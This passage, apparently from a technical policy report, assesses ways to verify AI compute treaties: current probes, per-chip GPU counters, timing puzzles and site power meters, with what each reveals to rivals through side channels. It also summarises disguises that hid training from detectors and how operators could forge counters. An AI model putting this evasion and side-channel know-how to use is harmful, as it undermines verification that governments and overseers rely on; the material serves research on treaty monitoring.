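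The reference also has to cover normal variation. When Kimpson built one from a few minutes of a single session, it flagged 29% of the same type of work on other days. One built from several sessions flagged 0.6%. All of these results come from one chip running one small model of 168 million weights. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them every few weeks would have much more to record, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

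Classifiers can also mislabel unfamiliar work. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to the new data. The one trained on examples of disguised training caught every hidden run in this comparison, but it also classed all the honest prompt-reading as training. The one trained without those examples made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. The 97% accuracy on unseen models may therefore not carry over to a different measurement set-up or a different way of serving users. The signature method avoids this problem by learning from the chip it monitors, but it requires the verifier to trust the reference.

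The reference itself leaks information about the operator's work, because it is a detailed set of recordings, labelled by type of work, that the verifier needs for as long as the monitoring lasts. Capping the monitor's sampling rate would protect little unless the cap also applied to the reference.

### Type of work without the amount

Both studies used a probe that registers only fluctuations in current faster than about 34 a second, so a chip drawing a constant 10 amps and one drawing a constant 50 amps would produce the same flat record. Energy can't be calculated from this record because that requires the average power, and the probe omits the average current. Neither study recorded the voltage alongside the current, and Kimpson's probe also missed any current the chip drew through its slot on the circuit board.

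Total energy use therefore can't be calculated from these recordings, even at ten million readings a second, although an ordinary electricity meter measures it. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which would apply only if the energy totals could be calculated from the recordings. To check a compute cap, a verifier would need a second instrument or a different type of current sensor that registers steady current.

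The probe could still provide a rough check on the amount of computing, because its readings can distinguish a busy chip from an idle one. Multiplying the busy hours by the chip's top speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations, though the true number could be far lower if utilisation is low.

The probe is better suited to questions about the type of workload, which arise with undeclared runs, false declarations and pauses that forbid only training. It provides no information about chips without a probe.

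A probe that misses fluctuations slower than 34 cycles a second still reveals a training cadence of one cycle a second. The faster fluctuations it records become stronger and weaker with each phase of the training step, so anyone with the recording can work out the step time from how their strength varies. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses an estimate of this repetition rate as one of its features.

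### What researchers have recovered near a chip

Computer-security researchers have spent years studying what else such signals reveal. A side-channel attack extracts a secret from a physical by-product of computation, such as heat or a magnetic field. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) showed that a three-dollar magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable could reveal the design of a neural network. The signal dropped sharply whenever the GPU finished one operation and started the next, and each type of operation left a recognisable pattern.

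Later work has extended this. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up radio emissions from consumer GPUs several metres away. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, read the power and temperature that a data-centre GPU reports about itself, without an external sensor. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, tried to extract the model's weights.

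| Study | Position of the sensor | Readings per second | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Built into the GPU | 7 | The model's family (89% accuracy on average for language models); the number of layers or attention heads within a family |
| Maia and colleagues | Within millimetres of the power cable | 47,000 | The exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 networks; settings of convolutional layers (96–97% accuracy) |
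| Xiao and colleagues | Usually 1 metre away, at most 6 metres | 8 million, thinned to 10,000 before analysis | Types of layer (97.6% accuracy) and their settings (94.0%) |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Directly above or beside the circuits of a small chip | 20 billion | All 288 weights in one layer of a small network |
| Horvath and colleagues, longer range | 25 to 100 centimetres away | 4 million | The number of words or word-parts generated; signs of the batch size; faint traces of weights |

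#### Architecture

The oldest result, from Maia and colleagues, is the most relevant to a treaty probe. They measured at the power cable, as a verifier would, and took 47,000 readings a second. That is only about a quarter more than the slowest rate in Gargiulo and Kulp's thinning test, 38,000 a second, so a cap at that rate would leave a rival with almost the same time resolution. The networks Maia and colleagues studied were convolutional and recurrent, older designs than the transformers behind current language models, but some had more than 500 operations.

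Maia and colleagues thought that slower sampling would miss the shortest operations. Xiao and colleagues have since tested their system at 10,000 readings a second on 260 designs it had never seen, including transformers. It still recovered most of the architecture, though it was less accurate on some of the briefest layers, as Maia and colleagues would have predicted. The comparison isn't exact, because Xiao and colleagues captured the signal at a much higher rate and cleaned it before reducing it to 10,000 readings a second. Their signal also follows the GPU's memory activity more than the current in its cable. Still, it would be unwise to assume that 10,000 readings a second is too few to reveal an architecture.

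The experiment at seven readings a second may look more alarming than it is. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained their system on recordings of eight known language models and asked it which family a new recording belonged to. That is a multiple-choice question. A company's unreleased model would not be among the options, although a rival could still learn that it resembles one of them. The system also had the benefit of steady power levels, which rose with the size of the model and which the probes on the H200 don't register. (Nvidia's response to the finding was that these readings should be switched off in security-sensitive uses. A treaty based on chip counters would require the reverse.)

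#### Weights

A cap on the sampling rate would probably help a great deal here. At close range, Horvath and colleagues took about 22 readings per cycle of the chip's clock, because the weights affect the signal for only a few cycles at a time. At 38,000 readings a second, each reading would cover about 24,000 cycles. They also needed tens or hundreds of thousands of recordings to recover one weight. They chose the inputs to the network, which they say will not work against language models.

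The longer-range test used fewer readings, but the researchers had tuned a radio receiver to a narrow band around the GPU's clock frequency of 2.565 GHz. A current record filtered to below 19 kHz would contain nothing from that band. The researchers also assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights, and used two million recordings to search for an eighth among 5,106 possible values. In three trials, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe the attack as not yet practical.

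#### From these experiments to a treaty

All four studies recorded inference, usually on a single GPU. A treaty probe would stay in place for months and record training as well. Maia and colleagues suggest that training might make their attack more accurate because the same network runs repeatedly, although an analyst would first have to separate the forward passes from everything else. Large models could be harder to attack because their developers split them among many chips. Each probe would capture only part of the design, and a rival would have to work out how the parts fit together.

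A verifier's unfamiliarity with the hardware would offer little protection against leaks. Maia and colleagues' system correctly identified only 61% of the signal on an older GPU that was absent from its training data, compared with more than 96% when that GPU was included. But a verifier has to know which chips it is monitoring, and if it has developed a detector for them, it probably owns a few and could use them to collect training data.

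Metal shielding would block the radio signals at a distance, according to Horvath and colleagues, but it would not stop a probe that the operator has agreed to have inside the shield. The operator then has to rely on a limit on what the probe records, and no published experiment yet shows where that limit should be. The phases of training differ most below 200 Hz, so a much slower record might still identify training while losing the short operations that reveal an architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp have released all their recordings, so this could be tested directly by filtering them in stages down to 200 Hz and measuring at each stage how well a classifier recognises training and how well it can tell which of the seventeen models was running.

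## Once-a-second counters on every chip

Instead of using a probe, a verifier could read the counters that Nvidia GPUs already keep. This loses nearly all the fast detail but still covers each chip separately. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tests how well such readings reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip over the server's internal connection (PCIe).

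They made 1,404 recordings of 162 workloads (the paper's count, though its table lists 149) on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these, 867 are of training, and nearly half of those training runs were disguised. Another 352 are of inference, and the remaining 185 include scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle chips.

With 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not seen. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Five seconds of readings, or five per counter, gave almost the same accuracy (98.15%), and no window up to two minutes exceeded 99.0%.

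The 98.2% includes disguised training, but only of kinds the classifier had seen in other runs. Rahman and Tajdari also withheld each of 20 families of disguise from the classifier's training in turn, then tested it on the withheld family. It averaged 95.2% on families whose designers had no inside knowledge of it, but caught only 59% of the hardest. Designers who had studied an earlier version produced two more families. The classifier caught 43% of one, the lowest rate for any family, and 87% of the other. Once trained on examples of both, it caught everything. A classifier trained only on honest work did much worse and missed one family completely. A verifier would therefore need a stock of realistic disguises and would have to keep its classifier secret.

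Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more even when the family was new. The researchers attribute this partly to traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. None of the nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier can only have detected its side effects, such as pauses while chips wait for one another.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a treaty than the accuracy suggests. Suppose 10,000 chips do only permitted work and the verifier classifies each of them every 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would get about 37,000 false alarms an hour. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for months, so the verifier could wait to act until many chips have looked like training for hours. That works if the mistakes are scattered, but not if the classifier regularly mistakes one kind of inference for training, because a whole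 hall may be running that kind. The tests didn't include a service with many simultaneous users, which is what the operator of a suspected site would probably claim to be running.

### Several slow signals in place of a fast one

With one reading a second, a verifier can't record a training cadence of 0.9 Hz at its true frequency. But the counters cover power, memory use and utilisation, which together help distinguish training from other workloads. Cryptocurrency mining may draw as much power as training, but it usually needs less memory. Inference may fill the memory just as training does, but its power and utilisation tend to vary with incoming requests.

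Rahman and Tajdari stress a physical difference between training and inference. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. This constrains anyone who wants to hide training, but the counters don't record how much text a chip has processed. A chip running inference on three times as much text would use roughly the same energy as one that is training.

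Power and the other levels therefore cannot always distinguish training a model from only running it. In a separate test, the researchers compared the amount of arithmetic with the amount of data moved to and from memory for 286 ways of running a model without training it. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. They concluded that a classifier also has to use changes over time.

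The classifier calculates 166 features from each window. Most are simple statistics of single counters, such as the average, the spread and the extremes. Others measure repeating patterns, the growth of memory use, or how two counters vary together. In the version meant for deployment, one stage uses all the features to identify whether the work is AI. Another stage separates training from inference and ignores absolute levels, so it doesn't depend on the power or memory typical of a particular chip.

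### What one-minute averages would remove

The two-minute windows in this study still contain 120 readings of each counter. Averaging each counter over a minute before the verifier sees it would be a much bigger change, because it would leave only two values per window. The paper doesn't rank the features by importance, but the effect of averaging on each type of feature is fairly clear.

| What the classifier uses | What remains after one-minute averaging |
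|---|---|
| Average level of each counter; total energy | Everything, over whole minutes |
| Spread of the readings within a window | Differences between one minute and the next |
| Similarity of readings 1 to 20 seconds apart | Nothing |
| Rhythms in power | Rhythms slower than one cycle in two minutes |
| Growth of memory use in the first 30 seconds | The amount reached, but not the timing |
| Power and memory varying together | Slow changes only |

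The stage used to determine whether AI work is training would lose most of its evidence, because it does not use the levels that averaging preserves. The stage used to recognise AI work would lose less, partly because memory use changes slowly. *AEGIS* (2025), a study of how training jobs can share GPUs, ran 50 workloads for 200 seconds each after the GPU became active. In 46 of them, memory use never exceeded its peak from the first 30 seconds.

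Months of one-minute averages would also show patterns that a 30-second window can't. *MuxFlow* (2023) describes a typical online service in a company's inference cluster, where utilisation rose and fell through the day with the number of requests while memory use stayed flat. Training doesn't depend on when users are awake, but neither does inference on a large backlog of documents, so a steady load would be weak evidence of training.

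No one has published a test of whether one-minute averages of these counters can distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work. Their recordings would be poorly suited to the test because an average run lasted less than three minutes and would yield only two or three one-minute averages per counter.

The nearest evidence comes from scientific computing. In *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, Gallo, White and colleagues (2015) used data from Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas that collected processor, memory, network and storage counters every ten minutes. They averaged the counters over each job, and their classifier correctly identified which of 20 scientific programs was running in 97% of 100,000 test jobs. Averages can evidently carry a lot of information when there are enough different counters.

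But these were familiar programs running on ordinary processors. When Gallo and colleagues applied the classifier to jobs whose program they could not identify, many of them custom code, it could classify only about 20% or fewer with 80% confidence. An undeclared training run would probably use custom code too. The experiment is a reason to run the test on AI workloads, but it is weak evidence of what the result would be.

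### What the counters would tell a rival

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving for hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose for a model and its training) as well as for weights, data and code. The claim seems to hold for weights, because the attack that recovered them took many readings in each cycle of the chip's clock, whereas a reading once a second spans more than a billion cycles.

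The claim is much weaker for hyperparameters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022) recorded seven similar counters, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use, during training on a university cluster. Using one minute of data, their best classifier was 93% accurate at identifying which of 26 network designs was being trained. That figure may be too high, because one job often supplied recordings from several GPUs, and these could have ended up in both the training and the test data. The classifier also chose from a list of known designs, as in the attack by Chaudhuri and colleagues.

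Tang and colleagues took about nine readings a second, but their best method hardly depended on that speed. It reduced each minute to 28 numbers that describe how large the seven signals were and how they varied together, regardless of the order of the readings. Slowing the counters to one reading a second would still leave 60 readings a minute, which would give a rougher estimate of the same 28 numbers, so the change would probably protect little. Chaudhuri and colleagues also relied on slow signals, including the chip's temperature, which climbed at a different rate for each model over two minutes.

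#### Model size

Memory use gives a rough upper limit on the size of a model. In a common training method (the Adam optimiser with mostly 16-bit arithmetic), each weight takes about 16 bytes, including the data the optimiser keeps for it. If 128 chips share one copy of a model and each reports 60 gigabytes in use, they hold 7.7 terabytes in total, enough for at most about 480 billion weights. The true number would be lower, because the memory in use also includes intermediate results and space the software has reserved in advance. The rival would also need to know how many chips share a copy.

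#### Job layout

With readings from every chip, a rival could find the chips that start and stop in the same second, which probably belong to one job, and so work out how many chips the job uses, how long it runs and when it is interrupted. The power readings would then give a fair idea of the job's total computation. If engineers have divided a model's layers among groups of chips, the rival could also look for the boundaries between groups, which may differ in memory use. This kind of analysis is ordinary. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), for example, uses telemetry to measure how evenly a job spreads its work over its GPUs and how steadily it runs.

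#### Efficiency

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that the standard utilisation counter registers only whether some program is running on the GPU, so a program that occupies one of an A100's 108 processing units can show 100% utilisation. To measure how many units were active, they read a more detailed set of Nvidia counters ten times a second. In the multi-GPU jobs they examined, these counters also showed regular bursts of communication. Rahman and Tajdari suggest strengthening detection by adding counters from the same set that measure the activity of the chip's matrix-multiplication units and the traffic on NVLink. Those counters would also give a rival much better data on efficiency.

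Users may well regard even once-a-second data as sensitive. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) collected similar readings, along with job names, on an academic cluster and let users opt out.

One-minute averages would barely reduce most of these leaks. Memory use, the number of chips in a job and the length of a run all change slowly, so they would remain visible. The averages would also remove much of the evidence that distinguishes training from inference. An operator would hide the layout of its jobs better by metering many chips together.

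### Readings that the operator controls

The detection rates assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls only its own software. Under a treaty, the monitored party owns the machine. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results would then depend on three protections:

- a route from the counters to the monitoring program that the operator cannot alter;
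- signed messages to the verifier, with safeguards against replaying old ones;
- a check at start-up that the monitoring program is the agreed version.

Current chips do not provide this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The H100's confidential computing mode protects a customer's work from the machine's owner, but Nvidia does not intend it to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state that owns the building could attempt. Nvidia's advice to Chaudhuri and colleagues about switching off telemetry also covers this mode, even though readings would be hardest to forge there.

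An external meter could check one of the nine counters, power. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. During honest work, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for every extra watt the GPU reported. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, which the plug registered but the GPU's counters couldn't. They added 180 to 230 watts to the GPU's own draw, compared with 68 to 80 watts for honest AI and scientific work. An operator who invented power readings would therefore have to make them agree with the meter, but could still invent values for memory or utilisation.

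#### Timing puzzles for an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy. Their verifier sends the chip a task and times the answer instead of relying on the counters. The answer arrives late if the chip is busy with something else.

They built four such tasks. The first is a search for a number that satisfies a random condition. If the chip tries R numbers a second and each has a chance p of success, the average time to a solution is 1/(Rp), and other work on the chip lowers R. Search times vary widely by luck, so the average of 100 searches still has a typical error of 10%. The second task is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, and its times vary much less. The third is a set of large matrix multiplications, which compete with AI work for the same circuits.

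The last task tests memory. The verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a result that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of such data, fetching it added more than a third of a second. When a model with 72 billion weights ran on the same chip, part of the data no longer fitted and the delay appeared.

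These signals require less trust than the counters, but they show only that other work is competing for the chip or its memory. Monfared and colleagues ran only inference alongside the puzzles, and they give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. Training would presumably slow the answers too, but their results offer no way to tell it from inference. The method seems best suited to a pause that stops all work, when any delay is suspicious.

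Three of the tasks run continuously, which uses extra power and slows the declared work. The memory test uses little power but takes up memory that a large model would need. The method for identifying hardware can recognise the type of GPU but not the individual chip, so a verifier could not be sure which of two identical chips had answered.

The puzzles leak less than nine counters would, though Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that response times may reveal coarse patterns in the operator's other work. They suggest adding random delays or noise to the answers, but this would also make a busy chip harder to detect, because the verifier judges the chip by the same response times.

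## A site power meter that reads several times a second

A verifier could put its own meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole site, so that it needs neither the operator's counters nor a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter can detect training at a site that has declared only inference. Using five minutes of readings, their detector found at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided that the meter took at least two readings a second and the operator did not try to hide the training.

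These results come from simulated power data in which each training step lasts about a second. Some of the largest training runs have much longer steps, which changes how often the meter needs to take readings.

### The simulated site

The training half of the simulation uses the training power model introduced earlier from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Steps repeat at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, with small random differences in length, and the chips spend 55% to 80% of each step at high power.

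Kimpson and colleagues added the slow drift that overheated chips and congested networks cause in real jobs, whose slowdowns can last from tens of seconds to hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a language model with 405 billion weights, reports that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips' clock speed.

Drift causes more trouble for a detector than random variation. Random variation blurs the cadence but leaves it centred on one frequency, where a detector can keep accumulating signal. Drift moves the centre, so a detector fixed on one frequency soon loses the signal.

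For inference, the researchers had no published model to follow and built their own from three parts:

- Text generation produces irregular fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz.
- In mixture-of-experts models, some parts of the model get more work than others, and this makes the fluctuations grow and shrink over several seconds.
- New prompts arrive at random, and each causes a burst of power lasting a tenth of a second.

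They deliberately made inference noisy. Its power draw fluctuates more than training's in the frequency range the detector searches, but it has no dominant frequency.

In the simulation, the main workload, whether training or inference, accounts for 90% of the site's peak power. The rest goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models with extra data. Even an honest site therefore produces some weak training rhythms, which the detector has to distinguish from a strong one.

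### How the tracker follows the cadence

The detector is a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and that physicists also use to search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
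3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is 0 for a typical frequency and 1 for one that is about 2.7 times as strong.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total L without jumping around too much.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where n is the number of frames and k_j is the position, from 1 to 23, of the frequency that the path occupies in frame j. The formula adds up L along the path and subtracts one point each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency. A path can therefore follow a drifting cadence if the cadence is strong enough to make up for the lost points. Noise also has strong frequencies in every frame, but they jump about, so a path that follows them loses most of what it gains.

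There are about 10^49 possible paths. The algorithm avoids checking each one by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each frame.

The tracker reports training when V exceeds about 0.91, a threshold that only 1% of simulated honest records exceed. A path that stayed at one frequency would reach this threshold if its fluctuations were typically about 2.5 times as strong as the median. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73.

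Dividing by the median also removes the effect of the load's size from V. A 10-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site with the same pattern would have almost the same V, so V is evidence about the type of work but cannot be used to check a compute cap.

### Which meters are fast enough

The tracker, using a meter that took 20 readings a second, found every training run when the cadence typically strayed by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it strayed by 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looked for one strong frequency across the whole record found 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% at 0.4 Hz of drift. Kimpson and colleagues gave a benchmark detector the exact statistics of both kinds of site, and it found every run. Better analysis could therefore add at most four percentage points against an operator who isn't hiding training runs.

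They then made the meter slower, either by taking fewer readings or by averaging each one over a longer window.

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Training runs found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 or 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Detection also stayed above about 90% with two readings a second, each covering half a second. Such a meter could cover every moment exactly once, so its readings would also add up to the site's total energy.

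The simulated meter has no anti-alias filter. A sharp one would raise the minimum reading rate from two a second to about 3.4. The equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. When it removed half of the power swing near the cadence, the tracker's detection rate fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

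The failures in the table result partly from how the tracker searches. It examines frequencies only up to half the sampling rate. At 0.5 readings a second that limit is 0.25 Hz, below the 0.3 Hz bottom of its search range, so it gives every record a score of zero. At one reading a second it can search only from 0.3 to 0.5 Hz. Aliasing moves about 40% of the simulated cadences into that range and the rest below it, which probably explains most of the drop to 33%. The tracker would miss the 0.1 Hz alias in the earlier example.

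One-second averaging removes fluctuations near 1 Hz but leaves most of those near 0.3 Hz, so even honest inference appears to have a strong slow rhythm. The verifier knows the averaging window, so it could correct for this, and a corrected detector would probably do better than 32%.

The paper's tests include neither correction, so these low detection rates don't prove that a one-second meter would hide an operator's step time. A rival might use a detector designed for slow data.

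### The cost of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in total. The tracker found at least 95% of five-minute records at 43 of those settings. One of the three exceptions hid 24% of records but made training take about 2.6 times as long, and another hid 12% but made it take about 4.8 times as long. The third hid 55% without slowing the chips, and a variant of it hid 73%, the most of any disguise.

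These last two disguises reduced how much the model learned from each computation. When the researchers trained a small language model this way, the disguise that hid 55% of records needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss (the measure of a model's errors). The one that hid 73% needed 93% more, or 81% after the researchers tuned the training settings to suit it. An operator would have little reason to choose the first, since the second hid more records and needed less extra computation.

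A 93% overhead would keep the chips busy for almost twice as long, giving the verifier's other checks more time to work. But the model in this test had only 30 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in Meta's model, and nobody has measured the overhead at large scale. An operator might also find a better disguise than these.

### Combining a day's evidence

A day contains 288 five-minute records, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest site would cause about three false alarms a day. One alarm is therefore weak evidence. But a disguise that hides most records still has to work for an entire training run.

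To combine the records, Kimpson and colleagues compare each score with the scores of 5,000 simulated honest records. The share of honest records that score at least as high is p, with a small correction so that it is never zero. They then convert p into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A record in the middle of the honest range has a p of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.71. A record at the top 1% mark has a multiplier of 5, and one that scores above all 5,000 has the maximum multiplier, about 35. The verifier starts with a running product of 1, multiplies it by each record's multiplier, and raises an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. Two records with the maximum multiplier would be enough, since 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250.

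At an honest site, the multipliers average no more than 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that their product ever exceeds 1,000 to at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. Three of 2,000 simulated days at honest sites caused an alarm.

The table gives the share of disguised runs that this method caught. The researchers simulated 200 runs for each disguise.

| Time watched | Disguise that hides 55% of records | Disguise that hides 73% of records |
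|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | Not given |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

In 25 of the 26 runs that make up the remaining 13%, the product was not growing on average, so the method would probably never raise an alarm, however long the monitoring lasted.

The method suits a treaty better than separate alarms from thousands of chips. With 100 honest sites, the chance that any of them ever caused a false alarm would be at most 10%. But this guarantee assumes that one high score at an honest site does not make the next more likely. A real site might run the same unusual but permitted work for weeks and produce one high score after another.

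### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a steady rhythm, which loads other than training also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including inference with requests at regular intervals, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and a chip's power controller. They classified the simulated records with three methods that used more features of the signal than the tracker does. Each method labelled at least 97% of the records from each of these loads as training.

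A faster meter would not solve this completely. One of the five loads did all the arithmetic of training and then discarded the update, which leaves no trained model but can produce exactly the same power record as real training. This is unlikely to happen by accident. Innocent loads that run in a regular pattern, such as a service that processes stored documents in equal batches, are a bigger concern.

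The power-controller case comes from a measurement on an A100, where the researchers found a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz caused by the card's own power management. This may matter less at a large site, because separate controllers aren't synchronised. Across 10,000 chips, their combined swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, whereas a synchronised training swing would be 10,000 times as large. A verifier could also list each site's known rhythms, but it would need access to the equipment to do so.

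If a treaty allows small training runs or fine-tuning, their rhythms may also trigger the tracker, which can't measure how large a run is. The method is therefore most useful at a site declared to run only inference, or during a pause that bans all training.

### How realistic the simulation is

The basic pattern of training is well established. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the same alternation of computing and communication in jobs that use tens of thousands of GPUs. The exact numbers in the simulation are less certain, because measurements from whole sites are mostly secret.

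Measurements from smaller systems are a poor substitute. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) includes recordings of fine-tuning on single machines with four GPUs. It reads the GPUs' sensors every tenth of a second and adds up their power, which leaves out everything between the chips and a site meter. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cadence changed the power of a single A100 by only about 0.4%, because a single card doesn't have to wait for others.

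The inference model has the weakest support, because the researchers have not compared it with real recordings. *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (Li, Mughees and colleagues, 2024) describes inference as driven by users and highly variable, which supports the model's general behaviour but not its particular frequencies. The real false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than the simulated one. If a service ran as many independent copies, their fluctuations would partly cancel out, making inference steadier than in the simulation. A service that ran in regular batches would look more like training.

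The training signal may also weaken as operators adopt power smoothing to protect the grid, a feature that Nvidia now offers on some GPUs.

### Training steps longer than a second

The simulated range of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz comes from grid reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Other estimates extend much lower. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for large training jobs, with possible ripples of 5 to 30 Hz during the computing phase. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites production measurements of swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds.

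The published details of Meta's 405-billion-weight model, Llama 3 405B, make it possible to estimate the step time of one very large run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each step processed about 16 million tokens for most of the run, so it needed about

6 × 405 billion × 16 million = 3.9 × 10^19 operations.

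Meta used 16,384 H100s, which each performed about 400 trillion operations a second, or about 6.6 × 10^18 in total, so one step took about 5.9 seconds. A benchmarking guide from Nvidia uses a slightly higher operation count for this model, which would make the step about 6.5 seconds. In another of Meta's configurations, 8,192 GPUs processed the same number of tokens per step at about 430 trillion operations a second each, so a step took about 11 seconds.

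Llama 3's step of 5.9 seconds gives a cadence of 0.17 Hz, well below the tracker's search range, which starts at 0.3 Hz. The tracker might still detect such a run, because the sharp changes in power also create oscillations at multiples of the cadence. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that if the chips compute for 80% of each step, the oscillation at twice the cadence is about 81% as large as the main one. For Llama 3 it would be at 0.34 Hz, just inside the search range. Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs this slow.

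The sampling limit requires more than two readings per step, so the required rate depends on the step time, and two readings a second is not a general threshold. The table applies this limit and the averaging formula, both given earlier, to a range of step times.

| Step time | Cadence | Readings must be closer together than | Swing left by one-second averages | Swing left by one-minute averages |
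|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 seconds | 1.5 Hz | 0.33 seconds | 21% | at most 0.4% |
| 1.1 seconds | 0.9 Hz | 0.56 seconds | 11% | at most 0.6% |
| 5.9 seconds (Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs) | 0.17 Hz | 3 seconds | 95% | at most 3% |
| 11 seconds (Llama 3, 8,192 GPUs) | 0.09 Hz | 5.5 seconds | 99% | at most 6% |
| 20 seconds | 0.05 Hz | 10 seconds | over 99% | at most 11% |

One-second averages would remove most of the swing from the runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, but almost none of it from a run like Llama 3. That would help a verifier detect very large runs with a slow meter. But an operator who agreed to one-second averages to protect its step time would not get that protection on such a run.

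Slower training steps take longer to detect, but the delay is small in a run that lasts for weeks. Half an hour of Llama 3 contains about as many steps as five minutes of training at one step a second. Other equipment may be a bigger problem, because Chaudhary and colleagues place the power variations of cooling systems below 0.1 Hz, in the same range as an 11-second step. A verifier who extended the search to lower frequencies would need to measure honest sites again and set a new threshold.

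Some jobs' power draw may change too fast for two readings a second to capture. Chaudhary and colleagues cite production measurements with substantial fluctuations up to 3 Hz, and a meter would need more than six readings a second to record those correctly.

Limiting the treaty meter might not keep a slow cadence secret. The US Department of Energy reports that phasor measurement units, which grid operators already use widely, are very good at detecting slow oscillations from large data centres. A rival with access to grid data might learn the step time without the treaty meter, depending on where these instruments are.

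### What the step time reveals about the model

The calculation for Llama 3 also works in reverse. A rival who knows the step time, the number of chips and the speed that each chip achieves can calculate

weights × tokens per step = step time × chips × operations per chip per second / 6

With a step time of 5.9 seconds and Meta's figures for the hardware, the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens per step comes to about 6.4 × 10^18. This fits a model with 400 billion weights and 16 million tokens per step, but also one with 800 billion weights and 8 million tokens, or 200 billion weights and 32 million tokens. The rival can't work out either number from the step time alone, but if it learns one from another source, such as memory readings or a leaked document, it can calculate the other.

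For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the weights that each token uses, so the total could be several times larger.

Guessing utilisation would introduce more error than the meter. Llama 3's training ran about 50 steps in five minutes, and if their lengths vary at random by a tenth, the average over that time is accurate to about 1.5%. The rival could estimate the number of chips from the site's power, but it would have to guess utilisation, which was between 38% and 43% in the configurations that Meta published. Guessing 40% when the true figure was 45% would make the product about 11% too low.

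Changes in the step time could also show a rival when the engineers changed the batch size and by how much. Meta raised the number of tokens per step from 4 million to 8 million and then to 16 million as training progressed. On the same chips at the same speed, each increase would have doubled the step time. The number of weights stays the same during a run like this, so a rival could attribute the longer steps to a larger batch.

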